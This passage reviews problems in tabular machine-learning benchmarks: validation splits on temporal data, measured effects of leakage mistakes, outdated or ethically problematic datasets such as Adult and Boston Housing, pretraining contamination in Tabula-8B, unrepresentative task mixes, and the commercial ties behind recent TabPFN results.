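Even with a fair test set, benchmark designers still have to decide how to choose the validation set. TabReD uses the latest rows for testing, the rows just before them for validation, and the earliest rows for training. This split imitates the passage of time, but no model trains on the most recent data available before the test period.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept TabReD's test sets and changed only how they divided the earlier rows into training and validation sets. When they drew the validation rows at random, the average performance of 11 methods improved by 2.17 per cent. The random split did not leak test data, because every test row was still later than all the training and validation rows. However, the scores became less stable, with their standard deviation rising by 154 per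 cent on average.

They traced the improvement to two causes by changing one thing at a time for three neural methods:

- **Training lag:** a model trained on old rows misses recent changes. Moving the training data up to the start of the test period, with the same validation rows, improved performance by 1.62 per cent.
- **Validation bias:** if the validation rows are much closer in time to the training rows than the test rows are, researchers will choose settings that work well only over short gaps. Making the two gaps more alike improved performance by 0.59 per cent.

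Cai and Ye then proposed training on the newest rows and validating on the oldest. This removes the lag and keeps the gap between training and validation similar to the gap between training and testing. The method assumes the data change at a fairly even rate. Performance improved by 2.18 per cent, about as much as with random validation, and the standard deviation rose by only 17 per cent.

These results qualify TabReD's conclusions about particular models. With random validation, the retrieval model ModernNCA came fourth of the 11 methods by average rank, so its poor showing in TabReD partly resulted from withholding recent rows. Random validation improved the simple neural network by 4.30 per cent, XGBoost by 1.79 and MLP-PLR by 0.73. Rubachev and colleagues had shuffled the validation rows as well as the test rows in their random splits, so some of the change in XGBoost's lead may be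 due to validation rather than overlap with the test set.

BeyondArena's results appear to contradict this finding. For three models on its temporal and grouped datasets, validation sets that respected time or groups almost always led to better test results than random ones. The difference may be due to how *Beyond IID* builds its validation sets. It divides the training period into intervals, validates on each in turn and averages the resulting models. Most of those models were therefore trained on the newest rows, which avoids much of the lag that Cai and Ye found in TabReD.

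### Measuring leaks on 2,047 datasets

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) is the largest comparison of leakage types. It uses 2,047 binary classification datasets, mostly from OpenML, with a median of 1,901 rows and 18 features. In most of the 28 core experiments, Roth ran a correct procedure and one with a single deliberate mistake on the same data, using the same random seed and five cross-validation folds, and measured the effect of the mistake as the difference in AUC. A further experiment examined temporal splits.

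| Mistake | Average change in AUC | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling the features with statistics from all rows, including test rows | 0.000 | 2,047 |
| Using the test set to decide when to stop training | +0.008 | 2,047 |
| Choosing an algorithm by its test score | +0.013 | 2,047 |
| Replacing categories with average target values computed from all rows | +0.021 | 1,208 |
| Choosing the best of 10 model configurations by test score | +0.040 | 2,047 |
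| Reporting the best of 10 random seeds | +0.045 | 2,047 |
| Including copies of test rows in training, at a 10 per cent duplication rate | +0.013 to +0.026 for models prone to memorising | Up to 2,047 |
| Using random splits on data with genuine timestamps | +0.023 | 14 |
| Using random splits on grouped data | +0.01 | 1 |

Scaling features before splitting the data, which textbooks often warn against, made no measurable difference. Choosing which configuration to report by looking at the test set had a large effect, raising the score on 92 per cent of datasets when there were 10 configurations to choose from.

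Some of that rise is real, because the correct procedure picked a configuration at random and the leaky one sometimes found a better model. Roth estimates that chance accounts for about 90 per cent of the gain on datasets of typical size but only 10 per cent at 10,000 rows, assuming that models trained with different seeds are equally good and differ only by luck. The seed figure is uncertain. In a second experiment, picking the best of 10 seeds gained 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, whose result doesn't depend on the seed.

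Roth's experiment with duplicates supports the memorisation formula. Roth tested six algorithms and divided each one's average gain by the standard deviation of its gains across datasets. At a 10 per cent duplication rate, this standardised effect was 0.37 for naive Bayes, 0.44 for logistic regression, 0.78 for XGBoost, 0.90 for random forests, 1.01 for nearest neighbours and 1.11 for single decision trees. The more readily an algorithm memorises individual rows, the larger the effect. Duplicates therefore raise scores unequally, which a reversal in rankings requires. The raw gains also roughly match the formula, since d(m − a) is 0.02 when d is 0.1, a is 0.8 and m is 1, though AUC and accuracy are different measures.

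The evidence on time is more limited. Roth searched 1,853 datasets and found 129 with columns whose names suggested time. Of these, 92 held currency prices, which served as a control because past prices should help little in predicting future ones. Another 23 were false matches, such as a column for hours worked per week. The remaining 14 had genuine timestamps.

On these datasets, Roth compared random splits with splits that always trained on the past and tested on the future, allowing for the smaller training sets that time-ordered splits require. Random splits gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average, but they scored higher on only 57 per cent of the datasets. The difference was 0.03 on the electricity data. On a credit card fraud dataset, it was 0.12 with a sample of 20,000 rows but only 0.013 with all 284,000. If the average uses the larger figure, this dataset accounts for more than a third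 of it. Random splits gave no gain on the currency data, as expected.

Roth tested overlap through groups on only one dataset, about clicks on advertisements. Most public datasets lose their identifier columns when uploaded, so there was little else to test. The average of 0.01 provides almost no evidence about medical data with many rows per patient.

Roth advises researchers to check first for choices made on the test set, then for the wrong kind of split in temporal or high-dimensional data, then for duplicates when using models that memorise, and last for mistakes in scaling. The problem in high-dimensional data is selecting features before splitting. This added 0.001 on tables with fewer features than rows, but 0.018 where there was more than one feature for every ten rows.

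The main effects replicated in the half of the datasets that Roth held back for confirmation. Roth has not yet released the raw results. Roth also develops software designed to prevent these mistakes, but the experiments didn't use it.

### Leaks in the data and leaks in the procedure

Roth's order of priorities is meant for researchers checking their own work and doesn't apply to suite curators. Most of the experiments measure leaks that a researcher introduces. Both the correct and faulty procedures use random splits of the same table, so any overlap already in the table raises both scores and largely cancels out of the difference between them. A dataset like compass could have inflated scores in both runs and still show no effect from a scaling mistake. Roth acknowledges that this kind of contamination also affects the correct procedure's score.

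Researchers often copy rows of a rare class to give it more weight in training. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of the same row can end up in both the training and test sets, as the existing duplicates in compass do. In Roth's experiments, this mistake raised AUC by 0.069 on samples of 2,000 rows and by 0.247 on samples of 50. SMOTE, a method that creates new rows by blending existing ones, inflated AUC by almost the same amount as plain copying. Splitting the data first fully prevents leakage from copies the researcher makes, but not from duplicates that were already in the table.

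A table with several rows per patient leaks information between training and test data only when someone splits it at random for a task that involves new patients. OpenML tasks come with ready-made splits, so the curator of a benchmark suite has usually chosen the split for everyone. If that split is random, a researcher can follow every rule about scaling, tuning and test sets and still report an inflated score.

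A mistake in one paper's procedure distorts that paper's results, and another team can expose it by rerunning the comparison. But overlap in a shared dataset favours the same kinds of model in every paper that uses it, so a rerun reproduces the error. Removing the overlap is also awkward because new results can then no longer be compared with old ones. For that reason, Tschalzev and colleagues kept artificial-characters and Gesture Phase, with the original random splits, in their rerun of TabZilla, but advised others not to use the datasets that way.

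## Datasets that have grown out of date

Researchers keep using old datasets partly so that they can compare new results with published ones. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who build AI safety benchmarks, notes that researchers reuse benchmark data long after conditions have changed. It finds no systematic way to signal that a benchmark is no longer useful.

Tschalzev and colleagues list outdated data among the common faults of tabular benchmarks, but "outdated" can mean at least four things. People may now solve the task with different methods. The dataset may be far smaller than those in use today. The world may have changed since the data was collected, or the meaning of its codes may have been lost. The dataset may also fall short of current ethical standards. Some of these problems distort comparisons between methods, while others hardly affect them.

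### Tasks that people now solve differently

For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) inspected 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmark studies to build a new suite. At least 16 were images of handwritten digits or letters, stored as tables. The curators excluded these tasks as "clearly outdated".

Images become a table when each pixel gets its own column. In MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the table has 784 pixel columns. Most tabular models ignore the order of the columns, so they have no information about which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network, a neural network designed for images, uses that information directly.

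Even when it was new, MNIST was a poor guide to image recognition in general, because it hardly showed the advantage of neural networks over other methods. *Datasets* reproduces a list of MNIST results from February 1999, in which the best convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7 per cent and a support vector machine, a general-purpose method, had one of 0.8 per cent. Such results were one reason why interest in neural networks dwindled in the 1990s. Researchers recognised the networks' clear superiority on images only later, on harder benchmarks such as ImageNet.

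Erickson and colleagues also excluded datasets of measurements extracted from images when they could not tell whether anyone still uses that approach. This may have removed some useful tasks, and they invite specialists to propose datasets for which tabular models remain a reasonable choice.

### Datasets from an era of small data

TabArena requires at least 500 training rows. For small datasets it holds out a third of the rows for testing, so a table needs about 750 rows to qualify. Erickson and colleagues found a publication date for 142 of the datasets that were too small, and only four of these were published after 2010. Many seem to come from textbooks and tutorials. The curators think the datasets date from a time when people collected data on a much smaller scale.

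The count covers only datasets already in one of the 13 collections. It shows that suite builders took their small tables from old sources, but people still work with small tables, for example in studies of rare diseases. Erickson and colleagues excluded the tiny datasets because these need different methods, and they hope to add some later with a separate evaluation.

Small test sets give noisy scores. If a researcher holds out 50 of the 150 flowers in the Iris dataset, misclassifying one more flower lowers accuracy by two percentage points. Small tables also favour particular models. Erickson and colleagues found that tabular foundation models were strongest on small data, as TabPFN had been in TabZilla. Rankings from a suite that inherits many tiny tables will therefore overstate how well these models suit someone with 100,000 rows.

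### The Adult census data

The Adult dataset has 48,842 rows, each describing one person in the United States. The task is to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. Researchers in machine learning fairness have relied heavily on the dataset because it records age, sex and race. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it.

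The Adult dataset comes from a 1994 survey, when the median income was $26,000. An income of $50,000 was then at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black Americans and the 89th for women. A model that guesses "below $50,000" for every woman is therefore right almost nine times in ten. Logistic regression is 85 per cent accurate on the whole dataset, 91.4 per cent on the Black people in it and 92.7 per cent on the women. Models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups, so Adult is an odd choice for studying that problem.

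Ding and colleagues wanted to know how much findings about fairness depended on the $50,000 income threshold. The public table records only whether a person's income exceeds it, so they had to trace the original survey records, which have more than 400 candidate variables. They found exact matches for 13 of Adult's 15 columns. One of the other two, fnlwgt, is a weight that the Census Bureau calculated to make the sample representative, rather than a characteristic of the person.

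"Retiring Adult" restored the actual incomes in the Adult dataset and moved the threshold for a high income between $6,000 and about $70,000. At each threshold, it trained a gradient-boosted model and applied three methods of making the predictions fairer. One aim was demographic parity, which requires a model to predict a high income equally often for each group. Enforcing parity reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. The trade-offs between different definitions of fairness also changed with the threshold. This problem with Adult isn't due to its age, because the dataset's $50,000 threshold was already unusually high in 1994.

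Ding and colleagues built replacement tasks from a larger survey, with data for every state and each year from 2014 to 2018. The tasks cover income, employment, public health insurance, commuting and moving house. The 2018 income task has 1,664,500 rows and keeps the $50,000 threshold, which had become a more ordinary income by then. Always guessing "below" is correct for 63.1 per cent of the rows, and a gradient-boosted model reaches 79.7 per cent.

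Ding and colleagues also used these data to test the effect of ageing directly. They trained a model on 2014 data and tested it on later years. Its accuracy had fallen slightly by 2018, while its departure from demographic parity stayed essentially constant. Testing a model on a different state from the one it was trained on had larger and less predictable effects on both. The ageing test covered only four years, so it can't show what happens over the decades that Adult has been in use.

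The disparity between groups persisted in newer data. In the reconstructed 1994 data, a model identified 58.0 per cent of White high earners and 46.5 per cent of Black high earners. In the 2018 data the figures were 66.5 and 51.7 per cent, so the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 points. The two surveys differ, but an analyst using Adult would at least have correctly identified which group's high earners the model missed more often.

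The old table is still in use. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes it as one of three de facto standards in fairness research, along with the criminal-justice dataset COMPAS and South German Credit. Its experiments use all three datasets and three of the replacement tasks.

### German credit and the meaning of its codes

South German Credit is Ulrike Grömping's corrected version of German Credit, in which eight columns were scrambled or misdescribed. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page *South German Credit* (2019), the loans date from 1973 to 1975. Of the 1,000 loans, 300 went bad, a far higher share than the bank actually experienced, because the sample deliberately included many bad loans. One column records whether the customer had a landline telephone, and another gives the loan amount in Deutschmarks after a transformation that nobody has been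 able to identify.

Wrong descriptions matter fairly little when a dataset is used to rank methods. If the documentation calls renters "owners", the column still separates the same customers into the same groups, and a model that treats the codes as categories learns the same risk for each. The error does harm when somebody tries to explain the model's decisions or orders the categories by their supposed meaning.

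The correction also revealed that one column combines sex with marital status and gives single men the same code as women who are not single. Researchers cannot recover a customer's sex from this column, so a study that uses it to compare the treatment of men and women compares the wrong groups.

The labels in Adult and German Credit were correct for the people they describe. Benchmarks for language models can age worse, because their official answers may become false. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checked the time-sensitive questions in several factual benchmarks and found that between 24 and 64 per cent of the answers were out of date by July 2025. The models it tested mostly agreed better with current facts than with the benchmarks' answers, so a scoring program could mark a correct reply wrong.

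### Boston Housing and changed standards

Boston Housing has 506 rows about neighbourhoods in and around Boston in the early 1970s. The task is to predict the median home value in each neighbourhood. David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld compiled the data for a 1978 paper on how much households would pay for cleaner air. It later became a standard teaching and benchmark dataset, and scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, included it.

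One of its 13 features, B, depends on the proportion of Black residents, Bk:

B = 1000(Bk − 0.63)²

Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset* explains the reasoning behind the variable B. Harrison and Rubinfeld assumed that White buyers' prejudice would lower prices as the Black share of the population rose from a low level, but that market discrimination would raise them where the share was very high. They gave no basis for placing the turning point at 63 per cent. The formula also loses information, since proportions of 0.53 and 0.73 both give a B of 10.

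Users reported the problem with the Boston housing dataset to scikit-learn's developers in 2020. By October, contributors had removed the dataset from the library's examples and tests. In *About the Boston housing prices dataset* (2020), a message to the scikit-learn mailing list, Olivier Grisel asked whether to deprecate the function that loads it, hide the function, or keep it and educate users. The maintainers deprecated the function in version 1.0 and scheduled its removal for version 1.2. The documentation page *sklearn.datasets.load_boston* discourages using the dataset except to teach about ethical problems in data science.

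Fairlearn, a library for assessing fairness, still offers the dataset for that purpose, with a warning. Its documentation points out that deleting B would not be enough. Another feature measures the share of "lower status" residents by schooling and occupation, and a model could use it as a stand-in for race.

These objections apply whether or not Boston Housing ranks methods correctly. Removing it does little harm to benchmarking, because scikit-learn recommends two other housing datasets. Erickson and colleagues also exclude Boston Housing on ethical grounds, although its 506 rows would have been too few for TabArena anyway.

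### What long public exposure does

A dataset that has been public for years has usually served as a test many thousands of times, so researchers could gradually fit their methods to its test rows. *Datasets* finds little sign of this in image recognition. On the test sets that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, the newest models kept their lead, even though their designers had the most time to adapt to the old images. This is possibly because researchers tend to publish only clear improvements, which filters out many small, lucky gains. Small tables may offer less protection against such fitting because Roth estimates that luck plays a larger part in their test scores.

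A newer danger is pretraining contamination, which occurs when a model's pretraining corpus contains benchmark data. XGBoost avoids this because it trains from scratch on each dataset, and the original TabPFN avoids it because it was pretrained on synthetic tables. A language model trained on web text, however, may have been trained on the whole benchmark, including the answers. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) cites earlier work by Bordt and colleagues, which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised the entire Iris and Wine datasets. Altering datasets to disrupt the models' memory of them lowered accuracy by six percentage points.

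Gorla and Puduppully examined Tabula-8B, a Llama 3 language model further trained on about four million tables from the web and GitHub. Its developers had reported that Tabula-8B, when given a few example rows, beat XGBoost and TabPFN by 5 to 15 percentage points. They had estimated that up to a third of the benchmark tables might be in the training corpus, but expected this to have little effect.

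The new study first compared Tabula-8B with a rule that always guesses the most common class, using 165 datasets from Kaggle. In 46 of them, the target was originally a number, and the benchmark splits its values into four equally common ranges so that a language model can choose one.

| Type of task | Datasets | Median gain over the commonest class | Datasets with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 64 | 2.5 points | 30 |
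| Several classes | 55 | −0.3 points | 30 |
| Four ranges of a number | 46 | About 33 points | 5 |

The model did no better than the simple rule on 65 of the 165 datasets. On one table about strokes it was right 94.9 per cent of the time, but 94.9 per cent of the rows belong to one class, so always guessing that class would do as well. The strong overall average came mostly from the number tasks, many of which concern share prices.

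Gorla and Puduppully then searched the training corpus for the ten datasets with the highest accuracy. Exact matching would have missed many copies, because a copied table can have shuffled rows and renamed columns. They looked instead for distinctive names and identifiers, combinations of values unlikely to occur by chance, and facts that would reveal the answer. They found some form of contamination in eight of the ten.

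The clearest case is a table about women's employment, on which Tabula-8B scored 99.6 per cent. All 753 test rows were in the corpus with their labels, though the test column "kids618" was called "k618" in the corpus. For five tables of share and Bitcoin prices, the researchers found examples of test rows together with the closing price the model had to predict. These tasks also have target leakage, because one of the inputs is an adjusted closing price that usually equals the target.

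Another of the eight, which asks for the weekday of an exercise session given its date, is more debatable. None of the sessions turned up in the corpus, but a search for one date together with the word "Tuesday" found 844 records in unrelated tables, most of them about power grids. The model may have memorised the calendar, which would be general knowledge rather than a leaked test. The task's worse fault is that the date already determines the answer.

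To estimate how much the training on tables had helped, Gorla and Puduppully gave the same Llama model general instruction training without any tables. This model, which they called Alpaca, averaged 58.6 per cent on the 119 tasks with ordinary classes, while Tabula-8B averaged 63.5 per cent. Leaving out five contaminated datasets reduced the difference only from 4.9 to 4.1 points, so the known contamination explains little of Tabula-8B's advantage on these tasks.

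The evidence is stronger for the number tasks. After Alpaca was trained on the four-range format using other datasets, Tabula-8B still led it by 17.9 points on 12 financial datasets, but the two were level on the other 14. The comparison may still miss some contamination, because Llama's original training data could include the same public tables, which would help both models.

Gorla and Puduppully call their finding a lower bound on the number of contaminated datasets. The corpus was too large for them to search completely, they did not systematically examine the lower-scoring datasets, and looser matching might have found more copies. Failing to find a dataset therefore does not prove that it is absent from the corpus. Nor is eight out of ten an estimate of the contamination rate among all 165 datasets, because the researchers chose the ten for their suspiciously high scores.

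A model can also be exposed to recent data. One of the contaminated Bitcoin tables runs to 2023, only a year before Tabula-8B appeared. A model doesn't necessarily remember a public table, however. On a blood-donation dataset available from both Kaggle and OpenML, Tabula-8B was right 55.3 per cent of the time, while always guessing the most common class would have been right 76.2 per cent of the time.

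### What old datasets can still show

None of TabArena's ten criteria for choosing datasets concerns age. Its 51 datasets include credit-g (OpenML's name for German Credit). They also include diabetes, which has 768 rows about women of Pima heritage, and splice, which asks a model to classify 3,190 short stretches of DNA. The loans in German Credit are about as old as the Boston housing data that the curators rejected.

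*Datasets* gives the main argument for keeping such data, which is that benchmark research studies algorithms rather than the people or things in the table. A researcher can use credit-g to test whether a method can handle 1,000 rows and a mixture of numbers and categories, and lenders still have tables like that. *Datasets* also cites some evidence for this argument, including the rebuilt image test sets and a study in which models ranked in much the same order across many datasets and a wide range of changes in the data.

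That evidence doesn't guarantee that a ranking of methods on one old table will hold on modern ones, as the handwritten digits showed. It is weaker still for fairness methods, because their trade-offs depend on how the outcome is distributed among groups. Ding and colleagues changed only the income threshold in Adult, and that changed how well the methods worked.

An old dataset cannot support claims about people today. A lender could not use credit-g to estimate how many current applicants will default, or to decide whether having a landline still indicates reliability. Even in the 1970s, the sample would have overstated the share of bad loans. The Diabetes dataset likewise describes one community at one time, so a hospital would need records of its own patients to know how accurate a model would be for them.

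The splice dataset is less vulnerable to changes in the population, since the biology it describes has not changed in a few decades. But specialised models for DNA sequences now exist, so one could object to splice for the same reason that TabArena's curators objected to handwritten digits.

The usefulness of any of these tables as a benchmark also depends on the method being tested. The credit-g dataset has been online for decades, which doesn't help a model trained from scratch. But its rows and labels may appear many times in a language model's training data, so the model's developers need to search that data before treating a high score as evidence of skill.

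## Task selections that do not represent real use

A benchmark suite can mislead even if every dataset in it is up to date, free of leaks and correctly split. An average over the suite counts each dataset equally, so the weight of a task type depends on how many datasets of that type the curators found, which in turn depends on what people happened to upload. The weight doesn't reflect how often anyone needs to solve such a task.

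### What an average over datasets measures

Suppose a share p of the tables in a suite are small and the rest are large. Model A is two percentage points more accurate than model B on small tables and three points less accurate on large ones. A's average lead is:

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

Model A leads by one point if 80 per cent of the tables are small, but model B leads by half a point if only half are. The winner changes when the share of small tables passes 60 per cent, although the models and their scores on each table size stay the same.

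No mix of tasks is right for everyone. A model's lead on small tables may be all that matters to a clinic with 800 patients, but it is irrelevant to a bank with millions of transactions. An overall average helps readers only if the suite's mix of tasks resembles their own. Otherwise they need separate results for each type of task.

A larger suite isn't necessarily more representative. Ye and colleagues argue that narrow coverage can bias a comparison, and they report that conclusions became more stable once they had enough datasets. Adding datasets reduces the influence of chance, but if they come from the same repositories, the average still reflects the mix of tasks in those repositories.

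### Many versions of one task

When Erickson and colleagues compiled TabArena, they set aside 254 datasets as alternative versions of others. Most came from PMLB, and 180 belonged to two families of artificial data. In 118 of them, the target is the result of an equation from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and the features are the equation's variables. The other 62 use a function devised by the statistician Jerome Friedman:

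y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

The Friedman versions differ in how many rows they have, how many columns they add to the five that matter, and how strongly the columns are correlated.

These two families make up 17 per cent of the 1,053 dataset names that Erickson and colleagues examined. A suite that kept them all would give about a sixth of its weight to textbook formulas. Most of the formulas are smooth, so they probably favour neural networks over trees, which approximate curves in steps.

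Repeated versions of a dataset also make a result look more certain than it is. A standard significance test treats each dataset as independent evidence, but a model that beats its rival on one Friedman dataset will probably beat it on most of the others, so 62 wins may provide little more evidence than one.

Some repeated tasks are harder to spot than formulas. The datasets kc1, kc2 and kc3 pose the same software-defect task and come from one source. Organisers of AutoML competitions released datasets under meaningless names, and most of these were altered copies of existing datasets. Later curators included both the originals and the copies without noticing.

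### Artificial and untraceable data

Rubachev and colleagues found that 13 of the 100 datasets they inspected either had no traceable source or were generated by an undocumented program. TabZilla had six such datasets out of 36, and the Grinsztajn et al. collection had one out of 44. A model can predict the targets in these datasets better than its rivals, but nobody can tell which real tasks that advantage would carry over to.

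Artificial data is still useful for checking whether a model ignores irrelevant columns or finds an interaction between two features, because the researcher knows the formula that generated the data. Erickson and colleagues accept this use but exclude all artificial data from TabArena, because a ranking of models for practical work should be based on practical tasks.

Their rule also excludes higgs and MiniBooNE, two sets of simulated particle-physics data created for machine learning. This exclusion is more debatable, since physicists do train models on simulated collisions and then apply them to measured ones. Erickson and colleagues say they excluded the two for consistency.

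### Images and measurements taken from them

Another 25 of the 100 datasets that Rubachev and colleagues inspected were not originally tabular. Some were images with one column per pixel, like the handwritten digits that TabArena's curators rejected as outdated. Others contained measurements that a program had extracted from images or other raw data. These kinds of data made up 12 of TabZilla's 36 datasets and seven of the 44 in the Grinsztajn et al. collection.

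Some tabular tasks derived from raw data such as images may be worth keeping. Rubachev and colleagues accept that these tasks are valid and useful, but object that specialised methods usually do much better on the raw data, so a gain for a tabular model may have no practical value. This objection is strong when the table contains pixel values, but weaker when it contains measurements extracted from the images. A laboratory may have recorded the size and shape of each cell but kept no images, in which case a tabular model is the only option.

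Erickson and colleagues accept datasets of extracted features only with evidence that tabular models remain a sensible choice for the task, which usually takes a specialist to judge. Including every such dataset would present them all as current practice, but excluding them all would leave out people who do work this way.

### Data collected for another purpose

People compiled many public tables to test a theory, find unusual cases or draw a chart. A curator can turn any of them into a benchmark task by choosing a column as the target, even if nobody needs to predict that column. Survey data are a common example. If a questionnaire asks about both income and political views, a model can predict one from the other, but a researcher with the completed questionnaires already knows both.

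Erickson and colleagues keep such a table only if its creators meant it for prediction or somebody later used it that way in a real application. They noticed that most of the tables they excluded under this rule were fairly simple. Earlier studies had solved some of them perfectly, and others had only a few features. An average that includes many of these tables will be a poor measure of the differences between good models.

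The rule may be too strict, because a table collected to study the causes of a disease could still contain realistic features and a realistic target. Erickson and colleagues are willing to reconsider such datasets if someone can describe a plausible use for the predictions.

### Too few features

Public tabular datasets also tend to have few features. Half of the datasets in the Grinsztajn et al. collection have 13 or fewer, and the median in TabZilla is 23, compared with 261 in TabReD's industrial data.

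Benchmark datasets differ from the data companies use partly because public tables often contain only summary information. A widely used dataset about flight delays identifies the airline and the two airports but leaves out most of what an airline would know on the day of the flight. Companies combine information from many internal systems and compute new features from it, but rarely publish the result. Data from Kaggle competitions comes closest to this, but only four of the 100 datasets in the earlier benchmarks came from those competitions.

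TabReD has eight datasets, each with between 98 and 1,026 features. Four come from Kaggle competitions, and Rubachev and colleagues adapted the feature-building code that contestants had shared for them. The other four come from a large technology company, presumably Yandex, where all four researchers work. These datasets cover restaurant cooking times, grocery deliveries, travel times in a navigation app and the weather.

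Wide tables expose problems that are hard to see in narrow ones. Many of their columns may be useless, and others may nearly duplicate one another. A method that looks for similar rows must measure similarity across several hundred columns, and the useless columns can outweigh the useful ones.

### Which advances carry over to industrial data

Researchers have long disagreed about whether neural networks or boosted trees work better on tabular data. In *Towards Quantifying the Effect of Datasets for Benchmarking*, Kohli, Feurer and colleagues (2024) examine the datasets used to compare the two. They note in the abstract that claims for either side typically rest on empirical comparisons, so the answer can depend on which datasets a study includes.

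Rubachev and colleagues tested this directly by measuring how much each of several recent improvements to neural networks gained over a simple network, both on an established benchmark and on TabReD. Two of the improvements helped on both benchmarks: averaging the predictions of several networks, and the richer encoding of numbers used in MLP-PLR.

Two other improvements had worked consistently on the established benchmark but did poorly on TabReD. One was retrieval, the method behind TabR and ModernNCA. The other was a longer training recipe, in which a network trains on many randomly altered copies of the training rows and, in one variant, also learns to reconstruct the originals.

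| Method | Average rank on TabReD |
|---|---|
| Several MLP-PLR networks averaged | 2.4 |
| XGBoost | 2.9 |
| LightGBM | 3.1 |
| CatBoost | 3.4 |
| MLP-PLR | 3.8 |
| Simple neural network | 5.0 |
| ModernNCA (retrieval) | 5.6 |
| TabR (retrieval) | 6.0 |
| Longer training | 6.0 |
| Longer training with reconstruction | 6.8 |

The ranks varied a good deal across the eight datasets, so small differences in the table mean little. There were also exceptions, as TabR had the second-best result of all methods on the weather data and longer training helped on two datasets. Rubachev and colleagues ran both retrieval models without the richer encoding of numbers to isolate the effect of retrieval, so the full versions might have scored higher.

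They suggest that the failures may occur because noisy and overlapping features make it harder to find useful neighbours, and because old training rows are poor guides to later test rows. TabReD differs from earlier suites in both its features and its use of temporal splits, so the comparison can't show how much each explanation contributes. The validation method also contributed, as Cai and Ye's results for ModernNCA showed.

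Rubachev, Gorishniy and Babenko had helped develop several of the methods they tested. Their group developed MLP-PLR, which did well, but also TabR and the longer training recipes, which did badly. The results are therefore hard to explain as self-promotion.

TabReD has its own selection bias. Rubachev and colleagues, who present it as an addition to existing benchmarks, say it favours industrial applications with large tables, heavily engineered features and gradual change over time. It has no datasets from medicine, science or social research, and its feature descriptions are not detailed enough for a language model to make use of the feature names. Someone with a table of 800 patients would learn more from a different suite.

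### Results by type of task

BeyondArena, the benchmark introduced in *Beyond IID* in June 2026, compares 11 models on 142 datasets. It reports results for 12 overlapping groups of datasets, such as temporal tasks or tables with text, so readers can see how model performance changes with the task. Three of the models are tabular foundation models. The researchers tuned most of the others, including boosted trees and neural networks trained from scratch, by trying 25 settings for each.

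The foundation models did best on small tables and on IID tasks. At least one of them was clearly ahead of every other type of model on half of the datasets and level with the best on another 20 per cent. They were clearly behind on the remaining 42 datasets. On average, tuned models led on temporal and grouped tasks, and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows, more than 100 columns, or a categorical feature with more than 50 values.

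These groups overlap, so a weakness on one can look like a weakness on another. For example, 57 per cent of the temporal datasets have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. Two of the foundation models did not run on tables that large, and the researchers filled the gaps with the scores of an untuned random forest. A model could therefore look bad at temporal tasks only because it had no results of its own on large datasets.

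To separate the effects, *Beyond IID* used a linear model to predict the rank of the best foundation model from all of a dataset's properties at once. This analysis added TabPFN-3, a newer foundation model that can handle large tables. Only two properties remained statistically significant: more than 100,000 training rows and a grouped split. The other apparent weaknesses, including the one on wide tables, were largely due to size. With only 142 datasets, the analysis could have missed smaller effects.

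BeyondArena has 120 datasets with up to 100,000 training rows and 22 with more. Its overall ranking therefore depends on the ratio of smaller to larger datasets, just as model A's lead depended on p. *Beyond IID* acknowledges that the overall leaderboard gives some types of task too much weight and others too little, and encourages researchers to base claims on a relevant subset.

The choice of tasks also affects what researchers try to improve. *Beyond IID* argues that standard benchmarks mostly contain tasks on which foundation models already excel, so developers compete for small gains on those tasks and neglect harder problems.

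### A newer model narrows the gap

Three months later, the company Prior Labs released a model aimed at several of these weaknesses. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the company adjusted the artificial tables used for pretraining to include more wide tables, more categorical columns with many values and more grouped data.

TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena. Tuned neural networks still did best on grouped, temporal and large datasets, but by much less than before. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of the older methods on grouped and temporal tasks. The June results therefore no longer describe the best available foundation model, except in showing that large tables are difficult for it.

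The result on grouped data depends partly on a change to the test. When each row has its own label, BeyondArena normally removes the column that identifies the group, to stop models from memorising it. Prior Labs restored that column for the TabPFN models. All test groups are new, so the column can't reveal their labels, but it identifies which training rows belong together. Prior Labs argues that tuned models already benefit from the groups, because their validation sets keep each group together.

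On grouped tables without the largest datasets, the column raised TabPFN-3.5's Elo rating on BeyondArena from 1240 to 1288, moving it from sixth place to first. A 400-point Elo lead corresponds to ten wins for every loss, but a 48-point lead means winning only about 57 per cent of comparisons, so the leading models must have been close together.

*Beyond IID* partly supports the change, since it had already found that removing the column put an earlier TabPFN model at a disadvantage. Prior Labs also tried giving the column to other models and found that only Google's TabFM benefited. But it checked this only with default settings, not with the tuned versions, which were the main competition. If Prior Labs chose the best format for each model from scores on these same datasets, the comparison may also be slightly too favourable.

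Prior Labs reports that members of the TabPFN-3.5 family also came first on six other benchmarks, including TALENT and TabArena. Wins on such different collections are less likely to result from one curator's choices. But the company picked the best member of the family for each benchmark, and on some benchmarks it compared its models only with older published results.

### Commercial ties

Many of the people who produce this evidence also build or sell the models. *Beyond IID* has ten authors, four of whom declared an affiliation with Prior Labs: Lennart Purucker, Nick Erickson, Alan Arazi and Frank Hutter, a co-founder of the company. Purucker and Hutter helped create the TabPFN models in the comparison. Gaël Varoquaux, who is affiliated with the software company probabl, and David Holzmüller helped create TabICLv2, a competing foundation model.

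By September, the Prior Labs team also included Andrej Tschalzev and Léo Grinsztajn, who were lead authors on two of the main studies of tabular benchmarks. Prior Labs lets researchers use TabPFN-3.5 for free but charges for commercial use, so it gains from a high ranking.

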